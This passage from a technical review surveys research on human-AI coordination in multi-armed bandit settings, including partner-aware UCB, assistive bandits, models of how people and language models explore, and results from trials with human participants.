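The 63% figure reflects a limit on computation. If the human's action serves only as a signal, four human actions can produce at most four different responses. The team must choose the four that satisfy as many preferences as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, which is known to be hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, unless RP = NP, no efficient algorithm can keep regret against a larger fraction both sublinear in the number of rounds and polynomial in the size of the game. RP = NP would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are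 quick to check.

All these guarantees assume that the sequence of preferences is fixed in advance. If an adversary chooses each preference after seeing the earlier rounds, regret can be linear for any learning algorithm. Suppose there are three possible orders, the human has two actions, and the team earns 1 only if the assistant names the right order. In hindsight, at least one order came up in at most a third of the rounds, so a fixed code for the other two would have succeeded in at least two thirds.

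While learning, however, the human and the assistant choose their policies independently, given what has happened so far. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the adversary can always find an order that they have at most a one-half chance of communicating correctly. The team therefore loses at least a sixth of a reward per round on average, or about 167 over 1,000 rounds. A better model of the partner would not help, because the preference changes in response to what the team does. People's preferences may also respond to an assistant's behaviour, but not necessarily in the most damaging way.

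The table below gives an adequate agent for each structure and the regret that results:

| Structure | Adequate agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| The same column is best in every row | Partner-blind UCB | Logarithmic if the partner's behaviour is fixed |
| The best column depends on the row, choices are simultaneous and reward records differ | Partner-aware follower with a better-informed leader | Logarithmic for $W=1$ and $L=2$ |
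| Both agents see the same rewards and use the same rule | Naive UCB | Logarithmic |
| Rewards are private, actions are visible and the agents can agree on a protocol | mUCB-Intervals | Logarithmic |
| Tasks need several agents, and communication is free | T-Coop-UCB | Close to the oracle in simulations, with no proof |
| Options have limited capacity, and the players can agree on a protocol | A-CAPELLA | Logarithmic |
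| The partner moves second and learns well | Partner-blind UCB with a widened bonus | About $\sqrt{ABT}$, or logarithmic with fixed gaps |
| Only the human sees the preference, and the assistant moves second | A separate adaptive learner for each human action | About $T^{3/4}$ against 63% of the best reward, or $\sqrt T$ with a shared code |
| As above, but an adversary adapts the preferences | None | Linear in the worst case |

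## What a wrong model of the partner costs

The partner-aware follower did well in simulations with a UCB leader, which explores steadily and changes its choices gradually, but a person may do neither. The harm from misjudging a partner depends partly on how wrong the prediction is and partly on whether the agent can make up for what the partner fails to do.

### A leader that stops exploring

Bıyık and colleagues also paired their follower with a leader that uses the knowledge-gradient rule. They chose this rule because Zhang and Yu (2013), in *Cheap but Clever*, had found that it predicted people's choices better than the optimal policy and three simpler rules did. Zhang and Yu's data came from 451 people who each played 20 bandit problems with four options and 15 rounds each.

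The rule plans as if the next choice were the last chance to learn, after which it would always pick the option that looks best. It makes a new plan every round, so it can still explore more than once. With $s$ rounds left after the current one, the score of option $k$ is

$$\hat\mu_k + s\left(\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_j \hat\mu_j^{+}\Big] - \max_j \hat\mu_j\right),$$

where $\hat\mu_j$ is the current estimate for option $j$ and $\hat\mu_j^{+}$ is the estimate after one more try of option $k$. The bracket measures how much that try would be expected to raise the best estimate.

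This bonus can be zero. *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook, 2016) proves that when rewards are bounded, the bracket is zero if no single result could change which option looks best. A longer horizon doesn't help, because the horizon only multiplies the bracket.

Suppose a knowledge-gradient leader in the running table starts with a uniform belief about each joint action. It has seen one failure in each of (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), and six successes in ten plays of (1,1). It therefore estimates a success rate of 0.33 for each of the first three and 0.58 for (1,1). One success in (0,0) would raise that estimate only to 0.5, so the leader sees no value in trying it. The leader stays in row 1 until its estimate for (1,1) drops below 0.5. Since (1,1) succeeds 60% of the time, there is a 70% chance that this never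 happens, even in an endless run. In that case, the team loses 0.2 satisfied customers per round.

A UCB leader with the same record can also get stuck if it explores as little as the simulated agents do. In a run of 1,000 rounds, its index for (0,0) would be 0.588, below the true mean of (1,1). But UCB's bonus grows with the horizon, so in a run of 10,000 rounds the index would be 0.679, and the leader would return to row 0 after about 75 plays of (1,1).

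Bıyık and colleagues averaged 100 runs with the knowledge-gradient leader and found linear regret for all three memory lengths they tried. The follower with $W=25$ had the lowest regret, whereas $W=1$ had been best with a UCB leader.

An example from Edwards and colleagues suggests a reason. Suppose option A has failed once, option B has failed twice, and many rounds remain. Their estimated success rates are 0.33 and 0.25. Another failure with A would not push it below B, but a success with B would lift it above A, so the rule picks B, even though B has the lower estimate and has been tried more often. If B succeeds, its estimate rises to 0.4. Now only a success with A could change the ranking, so the rule switches to A in the next round. A follower that expects the leader to repeat its last choice would be wrong in that round.

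### Why the follower cannot explore for the leader

Better predictions would not have made this regret sublinear. While the leader stays in row 1, the follower can only choose between (1,0) and (1,1), and even a follower that predicts perfectly will settle on (1,1).

Even a follower that knew (0,0) was best could not get the team to play it. If the follower switched to column 0 as a hint, the team would play (1,0) and its average reward would fall from 0.6 to 0.2. The leader would learn that (1,0) is poor, but its estimates for (0,0) and (1,1) would not change. The hint would work on a partner-blind leader, which keeps one average per row, because its average for row 1 would fall.

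It is less clear how far this applies to people, because they explore more than the rule predicts. The optimal policy always stays with an option that has just produced a reward, but Zhang and Yu found that people often leave it. In a companion paper, *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, they fit the same data better by combining the knowledge-gradient rule with a learner that expects rewards to change. On average, people behaved as if the options' reward rates were redrawn about every five rounds, although the experimenters had told them that the rates were drawn only once per game.

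A forgetful leader would not give up on (0,0) after one failure. In the fitted model, after ten rounds without trying an option, about 88% of a person's belief about it is replaced by the starting belief. From that starting belief, one success raises the estimate to 0.61, enough to make the option worth trying whenever (1,1) has recently done badly. The test by Bıyık and colleagues may therefore exaggerate how firmly people get stuck. However, a person who never stopped expecting change would also keep leaving (0,0) after finding it, so regret could still grow linearly.

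### Helping someone whose rewards are hidden

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) introduced the assistive bandit, in which the robot has more power. In each round, the person suggests an option, and the robot decides whether to use that option or another. The person then sees the result. The robot never sees a reward, so it can learn which options are good only from the person's suggestions.

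Unlike a partner-aware follower, the robot infers rewards from its partner's choices, and those inferences depend on what it assumes about the person.

If the person knows the best option and only occasionally suggests another, the robot can help simply by choosing the option the person has suggested most often. Suppose two options have mean rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, and the person suggests the better one 90% of the time. The bound that Chan and colleagues prove for this case limits the total expected loss to half a reward, however long the run.

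Their Proposition 4 shows that the same robot can fail with a person who is still learning. Suppose the person knows that one option succeeds 60% of the time but has never tried the other, which succeeds 80% of the time. The person is greedy and always suggests the option with the better average so far. They suggest the new option first, and the robot uses it. If it fails, which has a 20% chance of happening, its average is zero and the person goes back to the familiar option. If the robot breaks ties in favour of the latest suggestion, it does the same, and neither ever tries the new option again. This early failure alone lowers the average reward across all runs by 0.04 per round. The robot treats the person's suggestions as independent evidence about which option is best, but every suggestion after the first is based on the same failed trial.

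Proposition 2 gives a remedy in which the robot tries every option at increasingly rare scheduled times and otherwise uses the person's most frequent suggestion. If it explored only in rounds whose number is a perfect square, for example, it would do so 1,000 times in a million rounds. The person sees these results, and as the average for each option approaches its true mean, they begin to suggest the better option. The average loss per round therefore shrinks to zero, provided that the person suggests the option with the best average more often than any other.

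The robot can therefore make the person see results they would not have sought, which the follower in the kitchen can't do. This may take a long time, because the robot counts all past suggestions. After 1,000 suggestions of the worse option, the person has to suggest the better one more than 1,000 times before the robot adopts it.

Proposition 5 concerns a person who plays "win-stay, lose-shift", repeating an option after a success and switching at random after a failure. This is a poor way to play alone. If the two options have success rates of 0.8 and 0.6, the person leaves the better one 20% of the time and the worse one 40% of the time. They therefore spend a third of rounds on the worse option, and their regret grows linearly, by about 0.067 per round.

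A win-stay, lose-shift player is ideal for a robot to help when rewards are either 0 or 1. The player suggests the option the robot just used if it succeeded and another if it failed, so the robot can reconstruct every reward and use any bandit method, including the optimal one. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, such a player had an average regret of 3.5 with a robot's help, close to the 3.2 of the best player without help.

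Chan and colleagues generalise this with a lower bound on how much the person's suggestions must reveal. If there are $N$ options and the robot picks a wrong one with probability at most $f$, the suggestions so far must carry at least $(1-f)\log_2 N - 1$ bits of information about which option is best. With four options and a 10% error rate, that is 0.8 bits. Across 12 simulated ways of playing, those that revealed more in the first five rounds had lower regret when the robot helped (correlation −0.82). People who choose less randomly tend to be easier to help, even if they play worse alone.

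This advantage depends on the robot being free to ignore the person's suggestions. Chan and colleagues also simulated teams in which the person and the robot took turns, and teams in which the robot could learn from the person only by letting them act. Win-stay, lose-shift lost much of its advantage in these teams because every switch the person made affected the team's results.

### Assuming the wrong kind of learner

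To measure what happens when the robot trains with one kind of learner and then works with another, Chan and colleagues trained a neural network to assist each of six simulated players and tested each network with all six. The ε-greedy player picks the option with the best average so far 90% of the time and chooses at random otherwise. Thompson sampling draws plausible means, as described earlier. The "upper credible limit" player follows a noisy variant of UCB that researchers have used to model human choice, and the Gittins player follows a rule that is optimal for endless play with discounted rewards. The near-optimal player knows the best option from the start but occasionally picks another.

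The table gives the change in reward over 50 rounds compared with the same player alone:

| Actual player | Robot assumes ε-greedy | Win-stay, lose-shift | Thompson sampling | Upper credible limit | Gittins | Near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | **2.13** | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.94 | **3.75** | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.33 | 0.66 | **0.60** | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
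| Upper credible limit | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | **2.43** | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Gittins | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | **−0.71** | −1.50 |
| Near-optimal | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 | **1.46** |

An ε-greedy player gains 2.13 rewards with a robot that models the player correctly and loses 3.95 with one that assumes the player chooses near-optimally. This difference of about six rewards is large, since even a player who knew the best option from the start would expect only 40.

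The loss arises because the robot mistakes early experiments for preferences. In a separate test, Chan and colleagues had an observer infer the options' success rates from a player's first five choices. When the player was ε-greedy, used Thompson sampling or followed the upper credible limit, an observer that assumed the player chose near-optimally gave the true rates a lower probability density than the uniform prior did, so it would have done better to ignore the choices.

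A wrong model sometimes helped more than the right one. Players who used Thompson sampling or the upper credible limit gained slightly more from a robot trained for a different learner than from one trained for them. The Gittins player lost reward even with the right model. Chan and colleagues attribute that loss to their training method, which only approximates the best robot. Other small differences in the table may have the same cause.

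The safest assumption in the table is ε-greedy, which helped all four suboptimal learners. If the four are equally likely, a robot that assumes ε-greedy adds 1.29 rewards on average. One that always has the right model adds 2.23, and one that assumes near-optimal choice loses 1.21. A robot that assumes the Gittins model loses 0.78 on average even though it treats the person as learning, so it must also avoid assuming that the person learns too well.

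These players all follow simple rules, and real people may follow none of them. People may also misjudge rewards they have seen. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, simulated a risk-averse person and a robot that knew exactly how this bias worked. Where the risky option was better, the robot raised the average return from 81.98 to 84.12, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). An unbiased UCB player earned 100.44 in the same setting. Where the safe option was better, the robot's correction lowered the return from 161.41 to 159.18, because the bias had been helping.

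### When the AI chooses first

*Cooperative Bayesian Optimization for Imperfect Agents* (Khoshvishkaie, Mikkola and colleagues, 2024) studies a task closer to the kitchen one, in which neither side can overrule the other. The AI and a user search together for the highest point of an unknown function of two variables. The AI sets the first variable, the user sees it and sets the second, and both see the resulting value. The AI therefore has to predict how the user will respond to its choice.

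The AI models the user with two parameters, conservatism ($\alpha$) and a taste for exploration ($\beta$). After each result, the user's new belief is a mixture of the old belief, with weight $\alpha$, and the belief a perfect Bayesian would now hold, with weight $1-\alpha$. At $\alpha=1$ the user ignores new results. $\beta$ sets the size of the user's bonus for uncertain points. The AI estimates both parameters from the user's past choices, simulates how such a user would respond to each value it could set, and picks the most promising value.

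Khoshvishkaie and colleagues compared this planner with a "greedy" AI that finds the point with the highest index and sets its own half of it, much as a naive UCB agent does. The users were simulated too. Each run had 20 steps, and the score was the highest value found, on a scale up to 100:

| AI | α = 0.1, β = 0.2 | α = 0.6, β = 0.2 | α = 0.1, β = 0.7 | α = 0.6, β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with a user model | 77.5 | 76.2 | 79.3 | 73.5 |
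| Greedy | 71.0 | 69.4 | 69.5 | 67.5 |
| Random | 71.0 | 64.2 | 62.0 | 58.7 |

Averaged over the four kinds of user, the planner scored 76.6 and the greedy AI 69.4. A single agent that controlled both variables scored 88.9, so modelling the user closed a little over a third of the gap between the greedy AI and the single agent. The greedy AI was ahead in the first few steps because it went straight for the peaks it knew about, but it then stopped exploring.

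The spread around these averages is wide, about 25 points for the planner and 22 for the greedy AI. Khoshvishkaie and colleagues used only three functions, with ten sets of starting points for each, and they report no significance tests. The planner's lead is consistent across the four kinds of user, but its exact size is uncertain.

They also conclude that planning helps most with conservative users, but their scores don't support this. By their definition, users with $\alpha=0.6$ are conservative. With these users, the planner leads the greedy AI by 6.8 points when the users explore little and by 6.0 when they explore a lot. With users at $\alpha=0.1$, the leads are 6.5 and 9.8 points. The confusion may come from the paper's description of the experiment, which calls a user with $\alpha=0.1$ conservative. Even under that reading, the lead is larger for conservative users only when they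 explore a lot.

The planner lost its advantage when neither side had prior knowledge of the function, scoring 69.5 to the greedy AI's 72.1. Khoshvishkaie and colleagues suggest that the AI cannot plan usefully in the early rounds if it knows nothing about the function. In the other conditions, they gave the AI five points near a peak, and the planner scored 3 to 13 higher than the greedy AI. Oddly, both AIs scored higher when these points lay near a local peak than near the highest one.

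A perfect user model made almost no difference. The planner averaged 76.3 across the seven conditions when it knew the user's traits and prior knowledge from the start, and 76.6 when it had to estimate them. This suggests that errors in the estimated traits do little harm. But the simulated users followed the same equations as the AI's model, so the experiment did not test users who decide in some other way. In the assistive bandit, the harmful errors were wrong assumptions about how users decide.

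The planner is also partly protected against a bad user model. Its objective adds two terms, one for how good the user's likely response would be and one for how good the best responses would be according to the AI's own knowledge. Removing the second term lowered the score by 3.8 and 6.9 points with users who explored a lot, whose responses are hard to predict, and raised it by 2.1 and 1.4 points with the other users. Like the ε-greedy assumption, the second term slightly reduces performance with some partners but avoids a larger loss with others.

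Khoshvishkaie and colleagues did not test the planner with people, partly because it takes about a minute to choose each action. In a 20-step run, a person would wait about 20 minutes.

### How people and language models explore

Recent studies suggest that some of these partner models are more realistic than others. *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared people with language models and bandit algorithms on two tasks. In one, 45 people chose between two options with fixed average rewards for ten rounds at a time. In the other, 31 people chose among four options for 300 rounds as the average rewards drifted.

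They described each player by a formula in which the probability of choosing option $k$ is proportional to

$$\exp\{\beta\,[\,Q_k + \phi S_k + \rho I_k\,]\}.$$

Here $Q_k$ is the player's estimate of the option's reward, $S_k$ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and $I_k$ is 1 if the player chose the option in the previous round and 0 otherwise. A low $\beta$ means the player explores at random. A high $\phi$ means the player seeks out uncertain options, as UCB does, and a high $\rho$ means the player tends to repeat the last choice.

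People combined all three tendencies, and none of the simulated partners above does. A UCB leader seeks out uncertain options but never chooses at random, and an ε-greedy player explores only at random. Repetition helps a partner-aware follower because it makes recent choices a better guide to the next one. Random exploration makes them a worse guide, and it also makes people harder to help in the assistive bandit.

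People also had lower regret than UCB and the other algorithms in the task with drifting rewards. Expecting change helps in that task, although it wastes rounds when rewards are fixed. Someone who has worked in a real kitchen, where tastes shift, may have good reason to keep retrying burgers that once failed.

A robot that assumes people choose near-optimally therefore has the least realistic model of a person who is new to a task. The knowledge-gradient rule fits people well over 15 rounds, but only if the model also includes forgetting, and a rule that fits short games may fit poorly over hundreds of rounds. The histogram in partner-aware UCB requires no assumption about how the leader learns, but its predictions can still be poor.

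The partner may also be another AI system, such as a language model. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 play 100 rounds with two options, 200 times per condition. At the setting with the least randomness, when both options gave a reward 25% of the time, each model chose a single option at least 80% of the time in at least 90% of runs. After a failure, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched only 3% of the time and GPT-4.1 9%.

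This habit did not seem to reduce rewards when one option gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%. At the same setting, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 received 73 and 74 rewards per run, close to the 75 expected from always choosing the better option. But the models almost always tried the option labelled X first, and X was the better option here. Wang and colleagues had no condition in which Y was better, so their totals don't show how often a model would have stayed with a poor first choice.

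Other studies have found similar behaviour. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple explore-then-exploit methods beat language models on every task and with every limit on tries. When searching a landscape for its highest point, the models often settled early on a local peak and used most of their remaining tries nearby. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that prior associations bias how models explore, and that models with 8 billion parameters explored too little. A language model might therefore favour a familiar burger before any customer has tasted it.

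Wang and colleagues allowed the models only a one-token answer, which left no room for visible reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that models that reasoned before answering explored less at random and sought out uncertain options more. With two fixed options and 300 rounds, the regret of models with advanced reasoning closely matched UCB's. With four drifting options, reasoning reduced regret substantially, but the models still rarely sought out uncertain options. Zhang and colleagues tested models such as o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer ones may explore better.

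A language model that answers without reasoning would be an easy leader to predict, and a follower with $W=1$ would be right in nearly every round. The team could still spend the whole run in the wrong row, as it did with the knowledge-gradient leader. Bıyık and colleagues choose the leader by who sees rewards more reliably, and these results suggest that how readily each partner explores should count as well. The two criteria can conflict. If the partner that explores more readily also misses more rewards, making it the leader can also trap the team in the wrong row, for the reason given in the discussion of the regret guarantee.

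## Trials with human partners

Bıyık and colleagues ran two trials with people, one using a burger-stacking robot and the other an AI agent in an online casino. In both, the person led and the AI followed. People earned about 6% more with partner-aware UCB than with naive UCB, but Bıyık and colleagues tested no other algorithms in these trials.

### Stacking burgers

In the first trial, 58 people aged 18 to 69 each made burgers with a robot arm in the kitchen described earlier. Both partners chose at the same time. The person saw whether each customer was satisfied, but the robot detected only half of the satisfied ones. Because of the pandemic, only the first five participants worked with the physical robot, and the other 53 used an online interface.

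Each participant made 20 burgers with each algorithm, and half of them started with naive UCB. Each participant had the same success rates with both algorithms, but the rates differed between participants. The experimenters swapped the actions between the two sets so that people would not notice they were facing the same problem twice. The partner-aware robot predicted the person's choice from their last two choices ($W=2$), and both robots explored little ($c=0.01$).

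Twenty rounds are too few for a bandit algorithm to get past its early exploration, and the regret guarantee gives no useful bound on regret over so few rounds. Each robot therefore made 20 burgers with a simulated naive UCB partner before the participant took that partner's place. The results below exclude these simulated rounds.

Average regret was 2.7 with partner-aware UCB and 3.6 with naive UCB (p < .005). Partner-aware teams satisfied 13.5 out of 20 customers, and naive teams satisfied 12.7 (p < .05). If the success rates were random numbers between 0 and 1, always making the best burger would satisfy 16 customers on average, and choosing at random would satisfy 10. The partner-aware teams would have covered 58% of the distance from random choice to always making the best burger, and the naive teams 45%.

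The simulated rounds make this difference harder to interpret. Each robot used its own algorithm in those rounds, so the naive robot may have had poorer records, or even been in a deadlock, when the person arrived. Some of the 0.8 extra customers may therefore come from what the robot had learned before then. Giving both robots the same records at that point would have avoided this.

Bıyık and colleagues also noticed that AI researchers did better than other participants:

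| Participants | Regret with naive UCB | Regret with partner-aware UCB |
|---|---|---|
| 19 AI researchers | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 39 others | 4.1 | 3.1 |

AI researchers had significantly lower regret than the other participants with both robots (p < .05). The difference between the groups was 1.3, while partner-aware UCB reduced regret by 1.0 in each group. The researchers also had lower regret with the naive robot than the others had with the partner-aware one, so how well the person played mattered at least as much as the robot's algorithm. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that different users might need different algorithms, but the equal gains in this trial are no evidence of that.

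### A thousand rounds in a minute

In the second, much longer trial, 24 people aged 18 to 58 played four slot machines arranged in a two-by-two grid. The person picked the row and the AI agent picked the column, again at the same time. The agent saw only 40% of the coins they won and predicted the person's row from the last five choices. After a practice casino, each person played 25 casinos with each algorithm, for 1,000 rounds per casino. Both algorithms faced the same casinos with the same sequence of lucky and unlucky rounds, which reduced the role of chance.

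Over 25 casinos, people won an average of 18,825.8 coins with partner-aware UCB and 17,717.2 with naive UCB, a difference of about 44 coins per casino. Of the 24 participants, 23 had lower regret with partner-aware UCB, and the difference was significant for 14 of them. If neither algorithm had an advantage, the chance of at least 23 people doing better with partner-aware UCB would be about one in 670,000. The difference between the algorithms was also significant in a single test across all participants (p < .005).

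Results also varied much less from person to person with partner-aware UCB than with naive UCB. The paper gives an uncertainty of ±39.3 coins for the partner-aware agent's average and ±235.0 for the naive agent's, about six times as much. With the naive agent, success probably depended more on whether the person noticed a deadlock and gave in.

Partner-aware UCB had lower regret than naive UCB in 21 of the 25 casinos, and the difference was significant in 16. In the other four, the algorithms had similar regret. Bıyık and colleagues explain that some casinos were so easy that both algorithms quickly found the best machine, and others so hard that both did badly. In one hard casino, regret grew linearly with naive UCB but was levelling off with partner-aware UCB, so a longer run might have shown a difference between them.

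These results also bear on whether people stop exploring too soon, as the knowledge-gradient leader did. Bıyık and colleagues conclude from their trials that people often achieve sublinear regret. The casino trial is better evidence for this than the burger trial, whose 20 rounds are too few to show how regret grows.

However, participants finished each casino within a minute, which means they made at least 16 choices per second, or one every 60 milliseconds. Nobody can consider each choice separately at that speed. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) use research into human reaction times to build simulated partners that take an average of 140 to 190 milliseconds to act on what they see. In the casino, two or three more rounds would pass in that time. People probably held down a key for one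 row, watched the totals change and then decided whether to switch.

This would have made them unusually easy to predict. After five rounds in the same row, an agent that remembers five choices is certain to predict that row. To extend their proof, Bıyık and colleagues require the leader to repeat each choice at least four times if $W=5$, which takes only a quarter of a second at this speed. The casino may therefore have come closer to the conditions of the proof than its nominal setting of $L=1$ suggests.

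The speed may also have made naive UCB look worse. If a person needs six seconds to notice that the agent will not cooperate, the team loses 100 rounds in the casino. In a kitchen, the same person might notice after three or four burgers.

### What participants thought of their partners

After working with each algorithm, participants rated five statements from 1 to 5. In both trials the average answers favoured partner-aware UCB on every statement, with these p-values:

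| Statement | Burgers | Casino |
|---|---|---|
| I could usually make the choice I wanted | < .005 | < .005 |
| The AI insisted on some poor options | < .005 | < .005 |
| The AI was easy to collaborate with | ≈ .07 | < .005 |
| The AI was annoying | ≈ .05 | < .005 |
| I could have done better alone | < .05 | < .005 |

In the burger trial, the result for ease of collaboration was not significant at the usual 5% level, and the result for annoyance was borderline. The clearest differences were in whether people got the burger they wanted and whether the robot insisted on a poor one, which fits the authors' view that deadlocks caused the annoyance.

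People's ratings of an AI teammate may partly reflect how well they did. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) covers 21 games that people played with an AI teammate. Those who won gave the teammate an average trust score of 3.36, and those who did not gave it 2.44. Casino players also won more coins with partner-aware UCB, which could have improved all their ratings of it. This explanation works less well for the statement about insisting on poor options, because that statement describes something the agent did.

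On average, casino players thought they could have earned more alone, even after working with the partner-aware agent. Bıyık and colleagues consider this reasonable because a lone player has no one to coordinate with. Neither trial had people play alone, so it is unknown whether the players were right. If they were, both agents would have reduced people's earnings, with partner-aware UCB reducing them less.

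### Comparisons the trials left out

Naive UCB is a weak baseline because it can keep playing its part of a joint action indefinitely, even when the person doesn't want that action. A partner-blind robot would not do this. If the person in the running example settled on row 0, the robot would learn that column 0 gives a higher reward and choose it. Its averages would become outdated whenever the person changed rows, but people who hold down a key rarely change rows. Also, two thirds of random two-by-two tables have no second local optimum for the team to get stuck in. A partner-blind robot might therefore have achieved much of the 6% gain. Bıyık and colleagues tested partner-blind UCB only in simulations where both agents ignored each other, so their results don't show how one such agent would do with a person.

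Another useful comparison would be a robot that makes the same kind of prediction without calculating UCBs. It could predict that the person will repeat their last choice, then add the ingredient that last satisfied a customer when combined with that choice. If this robot did as well as partner-aware UCB, the benefit would come from responding to the person's recent choices, and the exploration bonus would add little in short runs.

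In both trials the person saw every reward and the AI saw at most half of them. Many real AI systems would have better data than the person, such as complete sales records. The earlier calculation suggests that a UCB leader with less information than its partner could keep the team in the wrong row, and a person leading in that position might do the same. A trial could give the AI the better information and compare teams led by the person with teams led by the AI. When the AI led, the person would have to predict its choices, and neither trial shows how well people do that.

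The screens also made the person's task easier by displaying the number of successes and failures for each burger or machine, so participants did not have to remember past results. This probably made them behave more like a UCB leader and less like the forgetful learning models that fit Zhang and Yu's data. People might be harder for the robot to predict in a kitchen that doesn't display these counts.

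Every table in these trials had two rows and two columns, so a random prediction of the person's row would be right half the time. With ten rows, it would be right only a tenth of the time, and the person would need much longer to settle on one row. Larger tables were tested only in simulations, with simulated leaders.

### When the AI can only make suggestions

An earlier trial did include people playing alone. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) recruited 52 people online to play 30-round games with six slot machines to choose from. Each participant played alone and with four different AI agents. The agents only suggested which machine to play, and the person made every choice.

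Two of these agents were ε-greedy. One chose at random 10% of the time and the other 90% of the time. A third used UCB1, and the fourth used a "horizon-aware" version that explores less as the game goes on. It picks the option with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_j + \gamma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_j}},$$

where $\gamma$ falls steadily from 1 in the first round to 0 in the last. Halfway through a game, an option with five tries would have a bonus of 1.04 under UCB1 and about half that under the horizon-aware rule. Exploring late in a game is wasteful because few rounds remain in which to use the information.

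People playing alone had an average regret of 23, with rewards between 0 and 4 per round. The agents had the following results without a person, and people then rated them as partners:

| Agent | Regret alone | Trust rating | Average rank (1 = best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-aware UCB | 22 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| UCB1 | 23 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 10% random | 36 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% random | 40 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

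Only teams with horizon-aware UCB did better than people alone, and they also did better than the agent alone. An agent's performance on its own is a poor guide to its value as a partner. Teams with UCB1 had about 6 points more regret than teams with horizon-aware UCB, although the two agents differ by only 1 point on their own. Teams with the 10% random agent had about 2 points less regret than teams with UCB1, although the random agent does much worse than UCB1 on its own.

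The size of these differences is uncertain. Pandya and colleagues describe the 6-point difference as significant, but in the follow-up tests they report, horizon-aware UCB differed significantly only from the 90% random agent. The 2-point difference was not significant.

The experimenters asked people to choose a machine before showing them the suggestion, and then let them switch. People switched to the suggested machine in only about 4% of rounds, or roughly once per game. But the suggestions affected their later choices. When playing alone, people took 5.4 rounds on average to try a machine that horizon-aware UCB would have suggested, compared with fewer than two when they could see its suggestions.

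The casino agent could have influenced people in a similar way. People may explore more freely if the agent soon adapts to their row, and may give up on a good machine if it doesn't. The difference in earnings would then reflect changes in how people played as well as the agent's own choices. Bıyık and colleagues do not report whether people explored differently with the two algorithms.

Pandya and colleagues also divided participants into two groups by how they explored alone. The 21 people in the first group tried most machines early and then settled on one or two, while the 31 in the second kept exploring at about the same rate. In the first group, 57% got their best score with horizon-aware UCB and 7% with the 10% random agent. In the second, 16% got their best score with horizon-aware UCB and 39% with the 10% random agent.

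The paper concludes that people do better with agents that explore as they do. But the researchers sorted people into groups by hand, and a person's best score in a few 30-round games depends heavily on luck. According to a footnote, the second group's average regret was about the same with both agents. More of them did better with the 10% random agent, but those who did better with horizon-aware UCB did so by a larger margin.

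### Learning how much choice to leave a person

An AI can also learn how to work with people without predicting their individual choices. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,600 people who each played ten rounds of a wildfire game. The player sees a forest of 100 tiles and puts out one burning tile at a time while the fire spreads.

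An AI agent trained on the game gives every burning tile a score, scaled from 0 to 1. The system then lets the player choose only among tiles that score nearly as high as the best one. A tile $a$ is available if

$$\tilde q(a) + W \ge \tilde q(a_{\text{best}}) - \varepsilon,$$

where $\tilde q$ is the scaled score, $W$ is a small random boost and $\varepsilon$ sets how much choice the person has. If four tiles score 1, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.3, and the boost is negligible, then $\varepsilon = 0.1$ leaves the first two available. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the player can choose any burning tile, and at $\varepsilon = 0$ the AI in effect makes the decision.

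Straitouri and colleagues treat each value of $\varepsilon$ as an option in a bandit problem, with the result of a whole game as its reward. Because of the random boost, a small change in $\varepsilon$ changes the average result only slightly, so testing one value also gives information about nearby values. The algorithm starts by testing the midpoints of the two halves of the range, 0.25 and 0.75. It then drops any interval whose result is far behind the best, splits the remaining ones in half and tests those more often.

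With the best setting, people's average reward was 29.65% higher than when they played without help and 2.31% higher than the AI's when it played alone. The best settings were around 0.1, which gave people little freedom, but they used it well enough to improve on an agent that was much better than they were. The reward is a penalty for every tile that catches fire, so the percentages describe a reduction in damage.

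The 2.31% advantage over the AI was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but it may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the best setting from the same games they used to measure the advantage. They also tested the bandit algorithm on recorded games, so no participant played with a system that was still learning. The setting stayed the same within each game, although people might do better with more freedom in some situations than in others.

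This approach avoids the coordination problem in the kitchen, because the person sees the available actions before choosing and the AI does not act at the same time. But it requires an AI that has already learned the task fairly well. At the start of the burger trial's simulated rounds, the robot had no information about which burgers customers liked, so it would have had no basis for removing any.

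### Later trials and missing replications

No replication of the burger or casino trial appears to have been published as of early December 2026. Newer trials, usually in video games, test more complex forms of prediction but do not isolate its effect.

Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, built an agent that estimates where its partner is and what they will do next, even when the partner is out of sight. It had the highest average score of the methods they compared on three benchmarks, and they report that it also coordinated well with people. However, the agent also trained with a more varied set of simulated partners, so the higher score could come from that training, the predictions or both.

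*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes another agent, which sorts partners into types. The agent predicts the partner's next action under each type and then relies more on the types whose predictions were right. Its updating rule allows for a partner who changes strategy during the game, much as a short memory does in partner-aware UCB. The paper reports better results than existing agents with human partners in a cooking game. As with the agent by Yang and colleagues, the comparison is between complete agents that differ in several ways.

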